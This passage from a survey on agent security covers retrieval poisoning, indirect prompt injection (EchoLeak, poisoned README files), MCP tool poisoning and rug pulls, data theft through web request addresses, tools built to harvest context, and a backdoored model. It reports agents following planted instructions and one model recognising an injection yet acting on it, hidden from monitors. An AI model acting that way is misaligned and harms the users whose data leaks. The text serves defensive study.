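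The guarantee fails when planted passages outnumber genuine evidence, as they did in the original PoisonedRAG tests, where they took nearly all of the five places. It also fails for facts that appear only once. If one contract lists 30 days and one planted page lists 90, then g = 1, w = 0 and c = 1, and the vote is a tie.

### Clustering and filtering

TrustRAG uses clustering to find weakly supported passages before the model answers, and can also ask a language model to check them. TRIS, Bin Munir and colleagues' own defence, has three steps:

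1. It embeds the retrieved passages again with a different model, groups them by similarity, and keeps the largest group.
2. It removes passages whose wording has a pattern typical of PoisonedRAG.
3. If the company switches on this step, it asks a language model to answer without any documents, then removes passages that strongly contradict that answer.

Bin Munir and colleagues tested the defences against PoisonedRAG using GPT-3.5, with 100 questions per collection and 50 retrieved passages per question. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then the share of correct answers. With no attack, the system answered 74% to 82% of questions correctly.

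| Defence | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% / 33% | 87% / 13% | 64% / 32% |
| RobustRAG, simplified | 2% / 63% | 1% / 5% | 5% / 76% |
| TrustRAG, without its model check | 2% / 74% | 11% / 57% | 20% / 60% |
| TRIS, first two steps | 3% / 74% | 14% / 58% | 4% / 76% |

The table understates RobustRAG's performance. With a better setting, in a smaller test of 30 questions, it answered 67% of HotpotQA questions correctly and limited the attack success rate to 3%. But it needed 31 to 36 model calls per question, which would make a heavily used assistant slow and expensive.

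The strong TRIS results depend heavily on a wording pattern in one attack. On Natural Questions, the wording check alone cut attack success from 67% to 4%. When Bin Munir and colleagues reworded the poison to avoid that pattern, the search still found it and the wording check removed almost nothing. With the reworded poison, attack success was 45% with no defence and 32% with the first two steps. Adding the third step reduced it to 15% and raised correct answers from 43% to 61%, but took another 16 to 19 seconds per question. In a test of 30 questions with reworded poison, TrustRAG with its model check did about as well as TRIS. Nobody has yet tested TRIS against an attacker who also knows which embedding model it uses for grouping.

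The pump company's search returns five passages, which is too few for TRIS to group reliably. Attack success was 85% to 93% with so few passages, compared with 3% to 4% with ten or more. The third step also depends on the model having learned the answer in training. It produced no judgement on any of ten questions about events after the model's training. A public model is unlikely to have learned Halden's payment terms, so it would have no answer of its own to check the false page against.

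### Tracing a bad answer to its source

If a poisoned passage gets through, the company needs to find it. Once someone suspects an answer, RAGForensics traces it back to the documents behind it. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes TRACE, which looks for poison before the model answers. TRACE calculates which words in each retrieved passage most influence the model, then raises an alert if the same influential words recur across several passages. Those words often reveal the answer the attacker wanted.

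With settings that favour detection, TRACE caught 95% to 99% of PoisonedRAG attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, depending on the collection. RAGForensics caught 92% to 96% in the same tests. TRACE took about 1.2 seconds per question and RAGForensics about 9. TRACE needs access to the model's internal calculations, which a company renting a model over the internet usually doesn't have.

More balanced settings caught 88% of attacks and raised false alarms on 13% of clean questions. The false-alarm rate rose to 39% on a small set of questions for which at least three genuine documents supported the same answer. Such agreement is normal in a good knowledge base, and TRACE can't distinguish it from agreement among planted documents. At the detection-focused setting, TRACE also requires the same words to recur in at least three passages, so a single planted document like ToxicRAG's would probably not trigger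 it.

When the company finds the false page, deleting it may not be enough. Copies of the false claim can remain in overlapping chunks, cached answers and the agent's own notes. If the company has no record of which entries came from that page, it has to search for the claim, and may miss notes in which the agent reworded it.

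## Instructions hidden in retrieved content

A false page about Halden's payment terms can make an answer wrong, but planted instructions can do more damage because the assistant may carry them out with its tools. In an indirect prompt injection attack, someone places instructions in content the model reads, and the model follows them as if the user had given them.

In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) named the attack "indirect prompt injection" and gave the first systematic account of it. Earlier researchers had assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. But when an application fetches outside text, a stranger can reach other people's assistants through that text without opening the application. Greshake and colleagues compared processing such text to running code from an unknown source.

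### From placement to action

At the pump company, an attack could go as follows.

1. **Placement.** A stranger emails the accounts department with a dull question about a delivery. Lower down, the email asks for copies of supplier contracts to go to an outside address.
2. **Retrieval.** Two days later, the clerk asks the assistant to summarise the week's supplier emails. The mailbox tool returns the stranger's email with the others, and the application adds them all to the context window.
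3. **Interpretation.** The model reads the clerk's request and the stranger's as one sequence of text. It may treat the second as part of its task.
4. **Action.** The model produces one tool call to fetch the contracts and another to send them. The application runs both with the clerk's permissions.

An attacker can hide instructions in a document that a user later asks a model to summarize. The user has done nothing wrong, and an input filter that checks the user's prompt won't detect the attack, because the prompt contains only a harmless request for a summary. The attacker doesn't have to be online when the attack happens.

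The attack can fail at any step. The email may land in the spam folder, the model may ignore the request, or the application may ask the clerk to approve the message. The chance of harm is therefore a product:

P(harm) = P(model reads the text) × P(model follows it, once read) × P(action goes through, once attempted)

Most published attack success rates leave out the chance that the model will read the planted text, because the test makes sure that it does. A company can use these rates to estimate how its assistant might behave when a hostile email arrives, but not how often such emails will arrive.

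Attackers can make up for a low success rate by attacking many targets. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (a safety report published with the model), Anthropic points out that one email sent to a thousand inboxes can compromise every agent that summarises it.

### Web pages, emails, files and tool results

Greshake and colleagues sorted the delivery routes by how much the attacker has to do. An attacker can plant text on a web page and wait for a search to retrieve it, perhaps after using search engine optimization to raise the page's ranking. The Bing Chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser could read the page a user had open, and the researchers found that text on the page could steer the chatbot even when it was invisible to the user.

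Email is more direct, since the attacker chooses who receives it. Attackers can also put instructions in files, including documentation and the shared code that programming assistants read. Users can also introduce the instructions themselves by pasting a passage from a hostile site into a chatbot. In that case the instructions do go through the input filter, though the user may not know they are there.

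An agent receives most hidden instructions through tool results. A browsing tool returns the web page that contains them, a mailbox search returns the email, and a file reader returns the document. A tool can work as intended and still return instructions written by a third party. A malicious tool supplier has other ways to insert instructions, such as writing them into the tool's description.

The planted text can be short. It may simply direct the model to another page that holds the full instructions, so a filter that checks only the first text does not check the rest. For models that read images, the instructions can be in a picture.

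Greshake and colleagues demonstrated attacks on Bing's GPT-4 chatbot, on code-completion tools and on test applications they had built. The possible harms included most of those found in traditional computer security, from data theft and fraud to making a service unusable. An email assistant that reads and sends mail could forward the hidden instructions to new victims, like a computer worm.

The attacker often only had to give the model a goal. The model could then work out how to steer the conversation, and it sometimes ran further searches for evidence to support a planted claim. These demonstrations showed that such attacks were possible but didn't measure how often they succeeded.

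### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an outsider steal a company's internal data by sending one email. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, built a working attack in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from public accounts.

The attacker's email was plain text with no attachment. When the employee who received it later asked Copilot about an internal matter, Copilot's search retrieved the email along with the company's own files. Copilot followed the email's instructions and wrote the most sensitive details in its context into the web address of an image in its answer. The image loaded without the employee clicking on anything, and the request for it carried the details to the attacker's server.

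Copilot could not send emails on its own, but loading the image was enough to send the data out.

The attack got past three technical controls.

| Control | Purpose | Why it did not suffice |
|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | Block emails that contain instructions for Copilot | The email read like an ordinary business request to its human recipient |
| Link removal | Strip outside web addresses from Copilot's answers | The filter recognised the common way of writing a link but missed another valid one |
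| Content security policy | Stop the browser from loading images from unapproved sites | An approved Microsoft Teams service would fetch an outside address on the attacker's behalf |

These failures need different fixes. The classifier had to identify the purpose of a text, a problem common to all filters. The link filter had an ordinary software bug, which a developer can fix by listing every form a link can take. The content security policy worked as written, but its developers had approved a whole service without considering what that service would do on request.

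The employee was also unlikely to notice the attack. The email included an instruction for Copilot not to mention it, so the answer did not show where the odd image came from. At most, the employee would have seen what looked like a broken picture.

Microsoft began repairs in the spring and completed a fix on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. The public advisory followed on 11 June under the identifier CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, which is critical, and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5, which is high. Both scores measure how bad an attack could be. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against a customer.

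Reddy and Gujral ran no experiments, so their account of Microsoft's private filters is partly inference. They also go too far in calling EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft in a production system. The theft was a researchers' demonstration, and Willison's list of similar flaws in commercial products goes back to April 2023. EchoLeak is more useful as an unusually well-documented example of several defences failing in a row.

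### AgentDojo's tasks and metrics

Individual cases don't show how susceptible a model is in general. AgentDojo, a test environment that Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024, gives an agent realistic tasks and plants instructions in the data it has to read. It simulates an office workspace with email and a calendar, a Slack chat, a travel service and a bank. It has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill described in a file. Each of the 629 security cases pairs one of these tasks with an attacker's goal, such as sending money to the attacker. In the bank, pairing each of 16 tasks with each of 9 goals gives 144 cases.

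AgentDojo has three main metrics:

- **Benign utility** is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack.
- **Utility under attack** is the share of security cases in which it completes the user's task without doing anything the attacker wanted.
- **Targeted attack success rate** is the share of security cases in which it achieves the attacker's goal.

All three metrics are necessary. An agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. An agent can also resist the attacker but become confused and abandon the user's task, which only the second metric shows.

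AgentDojo scores a case by checking the simulated environment afterwards, for example to see whether the money moved. This is more reliable than asking another model whether the agent behaved well. But a model that does well on AgentDojo's standard attacks can still fail against new ones, as the 12 defences did when Nasr and colleagues tested them with adaptive attacks.

### When the user wants the agent to follow the document

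An agent that summarises emails could, in principle, ignore every instruction in them, but an agent that installs software has to follow some of the instructions it reads. Its user wants it to set up the software as the project's README file describes.

Kao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *You Told Me to Do It*, tested this situation with 500 real README files from the code-sharing site GitHub. They added a plausible-looking step to each file that would send a private file from the user's computer to an outside server belonging to the research team. The main tests used Anthropic's computer-use agent with Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from early 2025. An attack counted as successful only if the right file arrived at the server. Success rates reached 85%.

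When the step was in the README itself, the agent uploaded the private file in six of seven trials but emailed it in only one of seven, though both actions harm the user equally. Kao and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to be careful with email but not with equivalent file operations.

Moving the malicious step from the README to a page one or two links away made the attack slightly more effective. Uploads succeeded in all seven trials at that distance, and in three of seven with four or five links. Kao and colleagues recommend limiting agents to one level of links, but the attack succeeded in every trial with a single link.

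In a simulation with four models, 46% to 79% of attacks, depending on the model, got it to call a function that would have leaked data. These rates aren't comparable with the 85%, because an attack could count as successful without any data leaving the computer. Another agent, OpenDevin, followed the attacker's instructions, found the private file and issued the correct command to send it. The command failed because the isolated environment around the agent blocked outgoing traffic.

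Fifteen participants each reviewed three README files, and none of them identified an injected instruction as suspicious either. But the researchers had asked them to review the files for clarity and completeness, without mentioning security. The result shows that casual readers miss such instructions, but a security reviewer might do better.

GPT-4o, used as an automated check, flagged 90% of the altered files and none of the harmless ones when the planted step was in the README, but only 30% of the altered files when the step was behind a link. The results for linked steps support Kao and colleagues' conclusion that no detector they tried was reliable. GPT-4o did rather well on steps in the README itself, though the test appears to have been small.

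### Newer models and more attempts

Newer models resist such attacks much better than the models in that study, which are now old. The security firm Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people try to hijack agents, and it built a benchmark from the attacks that worked on several models. The version in Anthropic's Fable 5.1 system card has 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios, covering coding, tool use and control of a computer through its screen. The table shows the probability that an attacker succeeds at least once within a given number of attempts.

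| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best non-Claude model | – | – | 9.2% |
| Most other developers' models | – | – | 24% to 53% |

Claude Opus 4.5's late-2025 rates of 4.7% at one attempt and 63.0% at a hundred came from an earlier Gray Swan test (The Decoder, *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*), so the gap shows only the rough direction of progress. Anthropic released Fable 5.1's successor on 9 November 2026 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

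Gray Swan ran the benchmark, but Anthropic chose what to publish. The Claude models ran without their injection-specific safeguards, while the other companies' models may have had some. The comparison is fairer because it leaves out models that the competitions had targeted, since the attacks would have been tailored to them. However, an attacker who studies one model could achieve a higher success rate than any reported here.

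Anthropic's system card also includes tests with more determined attackers. The safeguards scan tool results for planted instructions and, in the browser test only, a second check blocks dangerous tool calls.

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios breached, no safeguards | Scenarios breached, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | 10 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0 of 110 |
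| Screen control, adaptive attacker | 200 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Coding, adaptive attacker | 200 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger adaptive attacker | 200 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |

The same model therefore looks nearly immune in one test and badly exposed in another. The browser attacks were developed against an older model, Opus 4.7, whereas Gray Swan had trained its coding attackers on the scenarios used in the test. Anthropic calls the coding test's threat model highly permissive, and it's right that a stranger emailing the pump company would have neither that practice nor 200 unnoticed tries. But attackers can practise on a popular product in private, and the tasks people give it are easy to guess.

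Much of the coding weakness comes from another safety feature. When a classifier suspects that a request involves a cyberattack, the system hands the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the strongest coding test, this happened to about 64% of requests. Every successful attack came through the older model, and none came through the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. That is encouraging, but the classifier may have diverted the most dangerous attacks before they reached Fable 5.1. Users get the combined system, so its higher attack success rate is the relevant one for them.

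A model that resists attacks in one setting may not resist them in another. VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, failed every time in a coding environment. When the model controlled a computer through its screen, 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with safeguards. By contrast, Fable 5.1 is far more vulnerable to adaptive attacks when coding than when controlling a computer through its screen.

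Some developers publish much less. The April 2026 system card for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 covered prompt injection in one section, according to VentureBeat. That section gave a score for robustness to known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services. A customer can't compare that score with success rates against an attacker who adapts over 200 attempts.

### Training models to ignore planted instructions

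Developers can train a model to resist planted instructions by giving it many tasks with such instructions in the data. They reward it for finishing the user's task and penalise it for following the planted text. In 2024, OpenAI described a more general version called the instruction hierarchy, which teaches the model to rank the developer's instructions above the user's, and the user's above anything in a tool result.

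The ranking helps when the email contains a request for something the clerk never mentioned. It helps less with a README, because the user has told the agent to follow the file. The model then has to identify which steps belong to a normal installation, and a well-disguised malicious step may look like the rest.

Training does not stop every attack, and people disagree about whether the remaining failure rate will become small enough to accept. Optimists can point to rapid progress. VentureBeat reported that, without safeguards, the share of attempts that succeeded against Anthropic's browser agent fell from 50.7% with Sonnet 4.6 to 31.5% with Opus 4.8 in May 2026. Fable 5.1's rate was 2.64%, although on a different set of tests. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios. Companies also accept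 that staff will sometimes fall for fraudulent emails, so refusing to use a model that is fooled less often than staff are may not make a company safer.

The pessimists can reply that a benchmark only covers attacks that someone has already found. The same Decoder article reports that attacks on Opus 5 had a success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. The later version added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and the rate rose to 4.8%. Part of the increase may come from the handovers to older models, which the later test included. OpenAI has acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved, and Anthropic, writing about its browser agent, calls it "an active area of research".

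A score of zero also doesn't show that the true success rate is zero. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of no successes in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Fable 5.1's browser test with safeguards had no successes in 1,100 attempts, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.27%. But the test made ten attempts at each of 110 scenarios, and attempts at the same scenario are hardly independent. Counting scenarios instead of attempts gives a limit of 2.7%. Both limits apply only to attacks like those in the test.

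Whether such a rate is tolerable depends mainly on what the agent can do. Suppose a planted instruction succeeds 0.1% of the time, as in Fable 5.1's first-attempt result:

expected loss per hostile email = 0.001 × loss if it succeeds

If one in 1,000 hostile emails succeeds, the expected loss for each one the assistant reads is £4.18 when the target is a £4,180 payment, and £2,000 when the target is a customer database whose theft would cost the company £2 million. An attacker who reaches 5,000 companies can expect about five successes.

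The average also combines settings with very different failure rates. Most of Fable 5.1's failures on the Gray Swan benchmark involved screen control, where the failure rate was 4.1% after 15 attempts, compared with 0.3% for coding and zero for tool use. An attacker will choose the weakest setting, so a company should use the rate for its own kind of agent and leave some margin for untried attacks.

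Current attack success rates may well be acceptable for an assistant that only summarises public web pages, because the worst outcome is usually a bad summary. The pessimists have the better argument about payments, deletions and messages that carry private data, where one successful attack can cause an irreversible loss. Training makes successful attacks rarer but doesn't limit what the agent can do when one succeeds.

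### Attacks outside the laboratory

High success rates in tests don't show that criminals are using the method. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, grades evidence about attacks on agents in four levels:

- **A:** researchers construct an attack and measure it under controlled conditions.
- **B:** a real product or published model shows the weakness, without proof of malicious use.
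- **C:** someone outside a laboratory suffers a confirmed compromise, or a deployed artefact proves to be malicious.
- **D:** someone asserts a capability or motive without a reproducible observation.

On this scale, the README experiments are level A. EchoLeak fits level B best, since the product was real and the theft was a demonstration. Its severity score of 9.3 doesn't move it to level C.

People outside security research have tried the technique. In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei reported that 17 research papers posted online contained hidden instructions for AI reviewers to give favourable reviews. Some of the instructions were in white text or tiny print. The papers' authors apparently wanted to influence any reviewer who gave the work to a chatbot. Finding the instructions doesn't show that they changed any review.

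Counts of planted instructions on the web or in email have the same limitation. They show that attackers consider the method worth trying, but confirming harm requires evidence that a particular agent read the text, followed it and completed the action. Matsuoka similarly holds that evidence for each step of a longer attack doesn't establish that anyone has carried out the whole sequence.

Confirmed cases may also be rare because victims don't notice. In an attack like EchoLeak, the employee asks a normal question and gets a plausible answer, and the request that carries the data out goes through an approved Microsoft service. If the pump company later learned that a competitor had Halden's contract, the clerk's prompts wouldn't show how it leaked. To trace the leak, the company would need a record of every text the model had read before each answer and tool call.

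## Attacks through tool descriptions and tool-call arguments

A tool's description is in the model's context window before the user asks for anything, whereas a hostile email gets there only when a tool returns it. Whoever writes the description can therefore influence which tools the model chooses and what it sends to them. That may include private data, even when the answer the user sees looks ordinary.

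### How tool poisoning works

Suppose the pump company connects its assistant to a free currency converter, which a stranger runs as an MCP server. The converter's description contains instructions for turning pounds into euros and a false rule about outgoing email. Even though the clerk never converts any money, the model reads the rule alongside the descriptions of the company's own tools and may apply it when writing to Halden, for example by changing the recipient's address.

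Tool poisoning means planting instructions in a tool's description or in other text that a server supplies about its tools. The security company Invariant Labs drew attention to it in April 2025. For example, the description of a file converter could include instructions for the model to email data from a clerk's mailbox to an attacker. The company's own mail tool would send the message with the clerk's permissions, so restricting what the converter can open doesn't stop the attack.

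*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) identifies three places where a server's text enters the context window. The model reads the tool description while it plans, the notes on each parameter while it fills in the arguments, and the result after the call. A hostile server can plant instructions in the result, just as an attacker can plant them in an email. MCP doesn't restrict the length or content of descriptions.

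Poisoned tool descriptions also exist outside laboratories. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis that found tool poisoning in 5.5% of 1,899 open-source MCP servers. That analysis looked at the servers' code, so it doesn't show whether any of them harmed a user.

### MCPTox

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) is the first large test of tool poisoning. It has 1,348 test cases, written with help from language models and based on 45 live MCP servers with 353 real tools. Each case pairs a harmless user request with one poisoned tool, whose description appears in the prompt alongside those of the server's real tools. The poisoned tool never runs; an attack succeeds if the model produces a call to a real tool that carries out the instruction planted in the poisoned description.

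The team tested 20 model settings, some of which were the same model with reasoning mode on or off. Attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average. The highest success rate was 72.8%, against OpenAI's o1-mini.

| Attack type | What the model does | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Direct trigger | The user asks for what the poisoned tool offers, and the model uses a real tool for something harmful | 36.7% |
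| Indirect trigger | The user asks for something else, and the model adds a harmful step | 26.7% |
| Altered argument | The model makes the call the user wanted, but with a changed value | 46.7% |

Attacks that alter a call's arguments may work best because the user asked for the call and only one value is wrong. In the clerk's case, the assistant would send the message about the invoice as requested, but to a different address.

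Models rarely refused. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, at a rate below 3%. Most failed attacks failed because the model ignored the planted text. In 18.9% of the failures, the model called the poisoned tool directly. The benchmark doesn't count that as a successful attack, but the tool's operator would still receive any data in the arguments.

Results from other prompt injection tests don't carry over to tool poisoning. Wang and colleagues moved planted instructions from InjecAgent, a benchmark of attacks in tool results, into tool descriptions, and at most 0.1% succeeded against a small Qwen model. They suggest that a tool result has more influence because it is the latest text the model has read.

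Among the models tested in MCPTox, all from 2025 or earlier, the more capable ones were often more vulnerable. Switching on reasoning raised the attack success rate against Qwen3-8B from 14.0% to 41.8%. Wang and colleagues attributed the pattern to better instruction-following.

### Newer models and completed attacks

That pattern doesn't hold for the newest models. In November 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli reported a test of 18 models, 12 frameworks (software kits for building agents) and 45 attack scenarios, for a total of 9,720 combinations. The overall attack success rate was 22.9%, with rates of 0.4% for Claude Fable 5, 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 49.7% for Amazon's Nova Pro. Fable 5 is highly capable, so a model can follow instructions well without being easy to hijack.

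MCPTox counts the calls a model produces. Shaikh and Montaruli also ran the tools and set up a server to record whatever it received. They classified each of the 2,113 successful attacks by the strongest evidence for it.

| Evidence | Share of successful attacks |
|---|---|
| The agent issued the call the attacker wanted | 64.9% |
| The agent also contacted the attacker's server | 23.0% |
| A secret arrived at that server | 12.1% |

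Confirmed theft of a secret was therefore much rarer than the headline rate suggests:

0.229 × 0.121 ≈ 0.028

or about 2.8% of tests. Some attacks may have had other goals, such as an unauthorised change to a file, so this is not the success rate of attempted thefts.

Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes identified the planted text as a prompt injection and then made the harmful call anyway. A monitor that read only the model's commentary could conclude that the model had resisted.

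### Whether the application adds protection

Huang and colleagues tried four attacks on each of seven applications that connect to MCP servers, using versions from November 2025. "Partial" means the attack ran but with warnings or limits.

| Application | Read private files | Log the user's activity | Show a disguised link | Run a remote script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Safe | Partial | Safe | Safe |
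| Continue | Safe | Safe | Partial | Safe |
| Claude Code | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Gemini CLI | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Cline | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Langflow | Partial | Partial | Safe | Partial |
| Cursor | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |

No application was safe against all four attacks. Five of the seven did not check tool descriptions before passing them to the model, and the other two checked them only partly. Much of the protection came from the model. Claude Desktop, Cline and Continue passed the file test because Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to read the files. Claude Code and Gemini CLI passed the link test because they run in a text terminal, which Huang and colleagues treated as unable to show a disguised link.

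Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of application matters more than the choice of model, but their evidence is weak. Cursor ran on its default mix of models while most of the other applications used Sonnet 4.5, so its four failures could partly reflect the models. Shaikh and Montaruli ran every model in every framework, which separates the two effects. Nine of their 12 frameworks had attack success rates between 23% and 26%, a spread that chance could explain, and none contained a deliberate defence. Two others did better by accident, including Pydantic AI, which had a rate of 16.6% because it rejects tools with duplicate names.

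Developers who build applications with these frameworks can, however, add a dialog where the user approves each call. Such dialogs help only if users can see what they are approving. In Claude Desktop, users had to scroll sideways to read long arguments in full.

Shaikh and Montaruli sent five vulnerability reports to four vendors, who rejected all of them. A company that connects an outside server shouldn't assume that anyone else has taken responsibility for checking the server's tool descriptions.

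### Scanning descriptions, and changes after approval

The company could scan descriptions itself. Shaikh and Montaruli built a scanner from commonly recommended checks. It rejected 20 of their 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged nine of 125 harmless descriptions (7.2%). The planted text was in the main description in only 26 of the scenarios, so even a perfect scan of that field would have missed the other 19.

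A server can also pass a scan and change afterwards. The currency converter might have a harmless description in March, when the company approves it, and a poisoned one in April. *MCP-38* (2026), a list of threats to MCP systems, calls this a "rug pull". The operator may have planned the change from the start, or someone else may have taken over a legitimate server. According to *ChainWatch* (2026), MCP clients have no built-in way to detect such a change, and the standard doesn't require a log of tool calls. A company that keeps no records of its own might never find out which description the model had read when it misdirected a message.

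An application can detect changed text by storing a fingerprint of each tool when the user approves it:

h = H(name, description, schema)

Here H is a cryptographic hash function, which turns any text into a short code. In practice, any edit to the text gives a different code, so the application can recompute h at each connection and ask for new approval if h has changed. It should accept only the latest approved version, because older versions may also have approved fingerprints. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes attacks in which a server reverts to an older version of a tool with known weaknesses.

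A fingerprint covers only the text the model reads. The operator can leave the description unchanged and alter the program behind it so that the server keeps copies of everything it receives. The company would then have to inspect what its assistant sends.

### Private data in the arguments of a web request

Private data can also leave in the address of a web request, as it did in EchoLeak. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay (2026) measured how often a planted instruction could make an agent send data this way. They used an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

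In each run, the user asked for a summary of a web page. The agent's software automatically fetched the page and put its title, description and text into the context window, which also held a secret such as an access key. The page contained an instruction to make a web request that included the secret. Lan and colleagues varied where the instruction sat on the page, whether the agent reached the page directly or through redirects, and whether the secret went out in one piece or several. They ran each of the 16 resulting configurations 30 times.

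The agent sent a request to the attacker's server in 423 of the 480 runs (88.1%, though the paper's summary gives 89%). It sent none in another 120 runs with harmless pages. In 95% of the successful attacks, the final answer was a harmless summary with no sign of the theft, so even a perfect output filter could have missed about 400 of the 423.

The position of the instruction made little difference. With direct delivery and a single request, the attack succeeded in every run when the instruction was in the page's title, text or links, and in 96.7% when it was in the description that the page supplies for search engines and previews, which a user who opens the page doesn't normally see. Inspecting requests individually is less effective when the agent splits the data across several. Sensitive data appeared in the first request in 96.7% of runs when the agent sent it whole, but in only 26.3%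 when it sent it in pieces.

The set-up favoured the attacker. The secret was already in the context window, so the agent didn't have to search for it, and the minimal system prompt included no security rules. Lan and colleagues tested only one small model, so we can't use its 88.1% to predict how a leading commercial model would behave. They argue that stronger models might be more vulnerable because they follow instructions better, but Fable 5's 0.4% in the tool-poisoning tests counts against this as a general rule. However, the planted instructions were simple and undisguised, so a more skilled attacker might do better against the same agent.

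### Prompt defences and network checks

Lan and colleagues then tested defences against one version of the attack, with 30 runs for each.

| Defence | Runs in which the agent tried to send data | Runs in which a request reached the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| System prompt that forbids following web content | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Tags that mark web content as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
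| Both of these | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Domain allowlist | 100% | 0% |
| "Redirect detection" | 83.3% | 0% |
| Keyword filter on web addresses | 23.3% | 0% |
| Check for random-looking text in web addresses | 0% | 0% |

The first three defences are requests to the model, which it often did not follow. The domain allowlist instead relies on software outside the model, which blocks the agent from contacting any website not on the list. In every run with the allowlist, the agent tried to send the secret and failed.

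That 0% was expected, because Lan and colleagues chose an attacker's domain that was clearly not on the list. The test confirms that the allowlist blocks requests to unlisted domains, but an allowlist can't stop data going to a listed site. In EchoLeak, for example, the request went through an approved Microsoft service. Lan and colleagues also warn that attackers can use compromised sites or redirects on trusted ones.

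The check called redirect detection is a pattern filter. It blocks addresses that are numeric, have certain domain endings, or contain any of a few suspicious words, but it doesn't follow redirects to see where they lead. Its perfect score shows only that the test attack matched one of the patterns.

The last two rows are harder to interpret. These filters act only after the model has produced a call, so the agent should have tried to send data as often as it did without a defence. Instead, attempts fell to 23.3% and zero. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids random-looking text when something is checking for it, but they don't describe any way for the model to know that the filter is there. Some other difference between the runs may be responsible, so these two results are weak evidence for the filters.

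The comparison also omits how much each defence would inconvenience honest users. The tested allowlist had four domains, too few for an assistant that researches suppliers on the open web. It would suit the pump company's payment assistant much better, since that assistant needs to reach only the bank, the mail server and a few internal systems.

### Tools designed to collect the conversation

An allowlist also fails if the company has approved the attacker's own tool, because the attacker receives any arguments the model passes to it. In *ContextLeak*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied tools whose names and descriptions lead an agent to choose them and to include private context in the arguments. They trained a language model to write such descriptions, using simulated users to see which worked.

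The table shows how often the agent chose the malicious tool. The main tests used Qwen-3-8B, the model the attack was trained against, and each simulated user had the malicious tool and a few ordinary ones. The last column shows, on a scale from 0 to 1, how closely the arguments matched the private text when Qwen chose the malicious tool.

| Private context | Chosen by Qwen-3-8B | Chosen by GPT-5.1 | Match (Qwen) |
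|---|---|---|---|
| The user's prompt | 92% | 71% | 0.99 |
| Earlier conversation | 89% | 67% | 0.85 |
| List of installed tools | 86% | 85% | 0.65 (share of names copied) |

The attack therefore transferred fairly well to a much stronger model from another company. It was less successful against Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6, which chose the malicious tool from a set of 20 in 22 of 100 cases. When it did, the match was 0.77. That rate is still serious for a program that may receive hundreds of requests a day, but all these figures assume that the user has already installed the malicious tool, and Jia and colleagues didn't measure how often people would.

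Four detectors used to scan the descriptions, one of them made for MCP tools, missed 97% to 100% of the malicious ones and flagged at most 2% of the harmless ones. The malicious descriptions contained no obvious command to steal anything. They presented the tool as generally useful and the extra context as necessary for good results, as descriptions of harmless tools often do.

Jia and colleagues also tested models with extra training against prompt injection. Two of them, StruQ and SecAlign, chose the prompt-stealing tool 8% and 10% of the time, versus 43% for the Llama model they came from. They also wrote worse arguments for ordinary tools, scoring 2.8 and 2.6 out of 10, compared with the Llama model's 3.6. The Llama model itself picked the right tool only 18% of the time, so the experiment is weak evidence of how such training would affect a competent agent.

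### Models with hidden behaviour

*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) studies a model that is itself compromised, whereas the attacks described so far plant text for an uncompromised model to read. Anyone can train an open model further and publish it as, say, an assistant for people who care for dementia patients. Zhang and Pei added a backdoor during this training. When a question contained certain ordinary words from the field, the model read the user's stored details and sent them out in a tool call that looked like a normal document search.

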